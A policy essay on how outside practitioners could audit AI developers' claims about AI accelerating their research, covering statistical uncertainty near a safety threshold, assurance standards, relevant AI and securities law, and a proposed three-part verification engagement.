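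Checking the arithmetic that closely would achieve little because the estimate is far too imprecise. Bot Mutiny gives METR's 95 percent interval for its own index estimate as 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about 16 percent. If the 1.97 were equally uncertain, there would be roughly a 46 percent chance that the true value was above 2. To be 95 percent confident that it was below 2, Anthropic would need a standard error of about 0.9 percent, about 17 times smaller. That would take about 300 times as many independent measurements, and a developer produces only a few major models a year.

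We can also turn the calculation around and ask which estimates would justify which words. With a standard error of 16 percent and 95 percent confidence:

| Estimate | Supportable wording |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.54 | "Less than 2" |
| From 1.54 to 2.60 | The estimate and its range, with a statement that the data can't show which side of 2 the true value is on |
| Above about 2.60 | "More than 2" |

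In the August report, Anthropic could have written: "One leading indicator implies that we are progressing 1.97 times as fast as before. The plausible range is 1.4 to 2.7, so we do not know whether we have passed 2." A practitioner could support that statement if Anthropic had calculated the range properly. METR's suggestion of "roughly two" is shorter and nearly as good.

Anthropic's original wording may still have matched the best guess at the time. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. But they leaned only slightly, which is weak support for a statement made without qualification.

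Engineers handle this kind of imprecision by adding a safety margin called a guard band. A factory that can't measure a part precisely accepts it only if the measurement clears the limit by more than the likely error. A safety policy with the same rule would take effect at an estimated speedup of about 1.54 instead of 2. The developer would then sometimes take expensive precautions when its true speedup was only 1.5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to miss a real doubling.

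The determination of 10 November raises a different difficulty because it depends on forecasts. Anthropic's policy applies when the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. Including expectations is sensible because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time test scores show it, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

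Accountants have a standard for forecasts, ISAE 3400. The practitioner gives limited assurance that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast, and an opinion on whether the company calculated the forecast properly from those assumptions. This is useful only if readers know the assumptions. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

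### What the law requires

Volkswagen and DWS paid large sums over false claims about their products. AI developers face weaker rules. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws and pledges requires them to obtain assurance on a speedup claim, though some penalise certain false statements.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an audit, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

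SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its own framework. The August claim was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so it may well fall under this rule. A claim about merged code on a recruitment page almost certainly would not. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and Anthropic could point out that its central estimate was below 2. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic has.

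California's rule on secrecy is more useful. A developer may redact documents it must publish, but it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule covers only the developer's own documents, so it would not apply to what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, but a contract with an evaluator could easily include the same terms.

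New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The amendments she agreed with the legislature make it resemble California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the act does not require audits. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must have independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators test what a model can do, and could satisfy the code without examining how fast the developer's research is going.

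President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

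A developer that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as deception. California law, by contrast, requires the dairy to have a specific figure assured in a specific year. IFP has asked Congress to require more transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated AI research.

### What securities law adds

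Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public exposes it to stricter rules on false or misleading statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. This liability begins when the statement takes effect. Anthropic's had not yet taken effect when the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. For claims made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

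The prospect of lawsuits may already have affected the company's wording. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing and found that on 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened in the past. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened, which would be a good reason for the change. On 10 November Anthropic also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

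Calling a speedup figure an opinion only partly protects a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want. A company that wrote "we believe AI has not doubled our pace" but omitted an internal estimate of a 1.97-fold speedup might therefore mislead investors. Forecasts have a statutory safe harbour, but it excludes initial public offerings.

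The SEC has already brought several cases over false claims about AI:

- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that guided its investments, and it had no such capability.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a system for taking drive-through orders, had misled investors about its AI. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, while people were still handling the great majority of orders. It paid no penalty.
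- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contract workers abroad did so, and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

In each case, the authorities could compare the claim with a simple fact, such as who had typed in the order. Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure is much harder to challenge this way. If the true gain were 2.5-fold, the company could reply that it had accurately reported what its staff said. Securities law gives a developer good reason to be careful with precise claims about its records, but less reason to be careful with vague ones.

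An advantage of securities law is that shareholders could sue a developer either for exaggerating its speedup and inflating the share price or for playing down an acceleration that later led to an accident or a government crackdown. A practitioner who consents to being named in a registration statement as an expert who certified part of it can also be liable for that part. An accounting firm carries insurance for this, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might reasonably refuse to be named.

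### An engagement in three parts

Some parts of a speedup claim meet the conditions for assurance much better than others, so it makes sense to divide the work of checking them and be open about what each check establishes.

**Counts and dates** suit agreed-upon procedures. A practitioner could check the reported dates when models reached most staff against access logs, recount merged code for weeks it chose itself, and match computing power to cloud invoices and headcount to payroll. The report would list each result, for example that 19 of 20 dates agreed and one was off by 16 days. It would give no overall conclusion, and readers wouldn't need one. Someone like Kwa, who wants to build an estimate from raw quantities, would prefer the list. An accounting firm could do this work now with little knowledge of AI.

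A defined index could receive assurance. The developer would first publish the tests, the models, the periods and the method of fitting the trend. The practitioner would build its own list of models from the training logs, rerun a sample of the tests, including some on unreleased models, and recalculate the slope. It would also confirm that the developer had published the results of the main alternative methods. Limited assurance would be enough for a figure the developer mentions as background. If the figure determines whether a safety threshold applies, the developer should pay for reasonable assurance, with materiality set by the distance to the threshold. A clean conclusion might read, "In our opinion, the company has calculated the ratio of 1.9, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, in all material respects in accordance with its published criteria."

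**AI's share of the acceleration** should be reported as a signed expert judgement with no assurance. Several named reviewers with full access would each write down an estimate and their reasons before discussing it. They would also list the evidence they could not see or could not publish. The report would give every estimate. If five reviewers put the share at 50, 70, 80, 80 and 90 percent, a median of 80 would hide that one of them credits AI with only half. METR presented its guess of 80 percent in nearly this way, but told readers only that its team had disagreed, not how widely.

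Readers may give the judgement about AI's share more weight because accountants signed the index. Accountants must already keep a report on agreed-upon procedures clearly distinct from any assurance report. The expert judgement should also be a separate document, with "no assurance" in its title. A developer that quotes any of the three documents in a prospectus or press release should have to name the one it is quoting. This would stop the developer from merging them, though a careless journalist still could.

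### Comparison with the AI field's own schemes

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first, which matches the best of what evaluators were doing when the paper appeared in January 2026, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

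These levels measure something different from limited and reasonable assurance, which accountants define by how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains for a particular figure. Brundage and colleagues set their levels largely by how much the auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company it examines. A practitioner who used the company's raw training logs and reran the tests to give reasonable assurance on a capability index would probably be working near the second level for that index. The practitioner would have established very little about the company as a whole. If the developer had created a false set of logs, as Volkswagen produced false test results, the practitioner might well miss it, as auditors could at any level below the fourth.

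Two of the paper's other ideas would improve the three-part engagement. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company selected, which would help when a developer submits its most convenient index. Each finding should also state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. This is important because the speedup changes so quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5. METR published its figure of 1.9 only six weeks later.

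The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider checks the developer's own work. In replication testing, assessors rerun the developer's tests. In a methodology review, they ask whether the tests measure what the developer says they measure, much as an assurance practitioner asks whether criteria are suitable. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. METR's reviews of the risk reports were largely holistic, and the assured index would combine replication testing with a methodology review.

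The Frontier Model Forum recommends replication for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Its example is a model that falls just below the danger level for autonomous AI research, which is very similar to the case of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. Replication would catch a mistake in the scoring. But if the assessors also got 1.97, we still wouldn't know whether the true value was above 2.

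The forum lets the developer decide the timing and depth of an assessment, and its report does not cover auditing. An assurance standard is more demanding because it requires practitioners to refuse a job if the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

### Is it too early to audit?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the field needs far more evidence before it needs verification. Her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI, to which faster AI research contributes. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies' claims about it are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses, finding creative ways to test them and publishing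 as much of the data as they can, so that readers have to trust only that the investigators aren't lying.

She argues that publishing the data would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, since they learn about one another mainly from public documents. It would also let scientists with no stake in the industry join the debate about standards, and let outsiders tell a good evaluator from a friendly one, which is very hard if they see only a verdict.

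Much of this applies to speedup claims. METR's team examined the same material and still disagreed about what it showed. If a firm signed a formal conclusion on AI's share of the acceleration, readers would not see that disagreement.

Some parts of the claim are already precise enough to check. An outside checker could confirm when a model reached Anthropic's staff, or how many chips the company was using, without a scientific breakthrough. Outside scientists need these facts for their own estimates, so checking them would add to the evidence Cotra wants. Having to write criteria would also usefully push developers to define their claims. A company that wanted assurance on "four times as productive" would first have to say what the phrase meant, which Redwood Research asked Anthropic to do in April.

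Transparency also has limits, which assurance was designed to address. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. She offers METR's investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face as a good example, but it left out its prompts and code. Six weeks after her essay, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. When evidence can't be made public, readers must trust either the developer or someone else who has examined the data, and they are better off if that person has to follow published rules.

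Both sides have some historical support. Companies were paying for checks on their emissions figures long before the IAASB wrote a standard for sustainability reports, and those checks helped show which rules were too loose. With carbon credits, however, certifiers wrote rules for baselines before anyone had compared the predictions with real forests, and verifiers approved credits under those rules for years. Once developers had sold the credits, many people had money at stake in the old method. An early standard for AI's causal share could become entrenched in the same way, so Cotra's advice to publish the evidence and the disagreements first seems right for that part of the claim.
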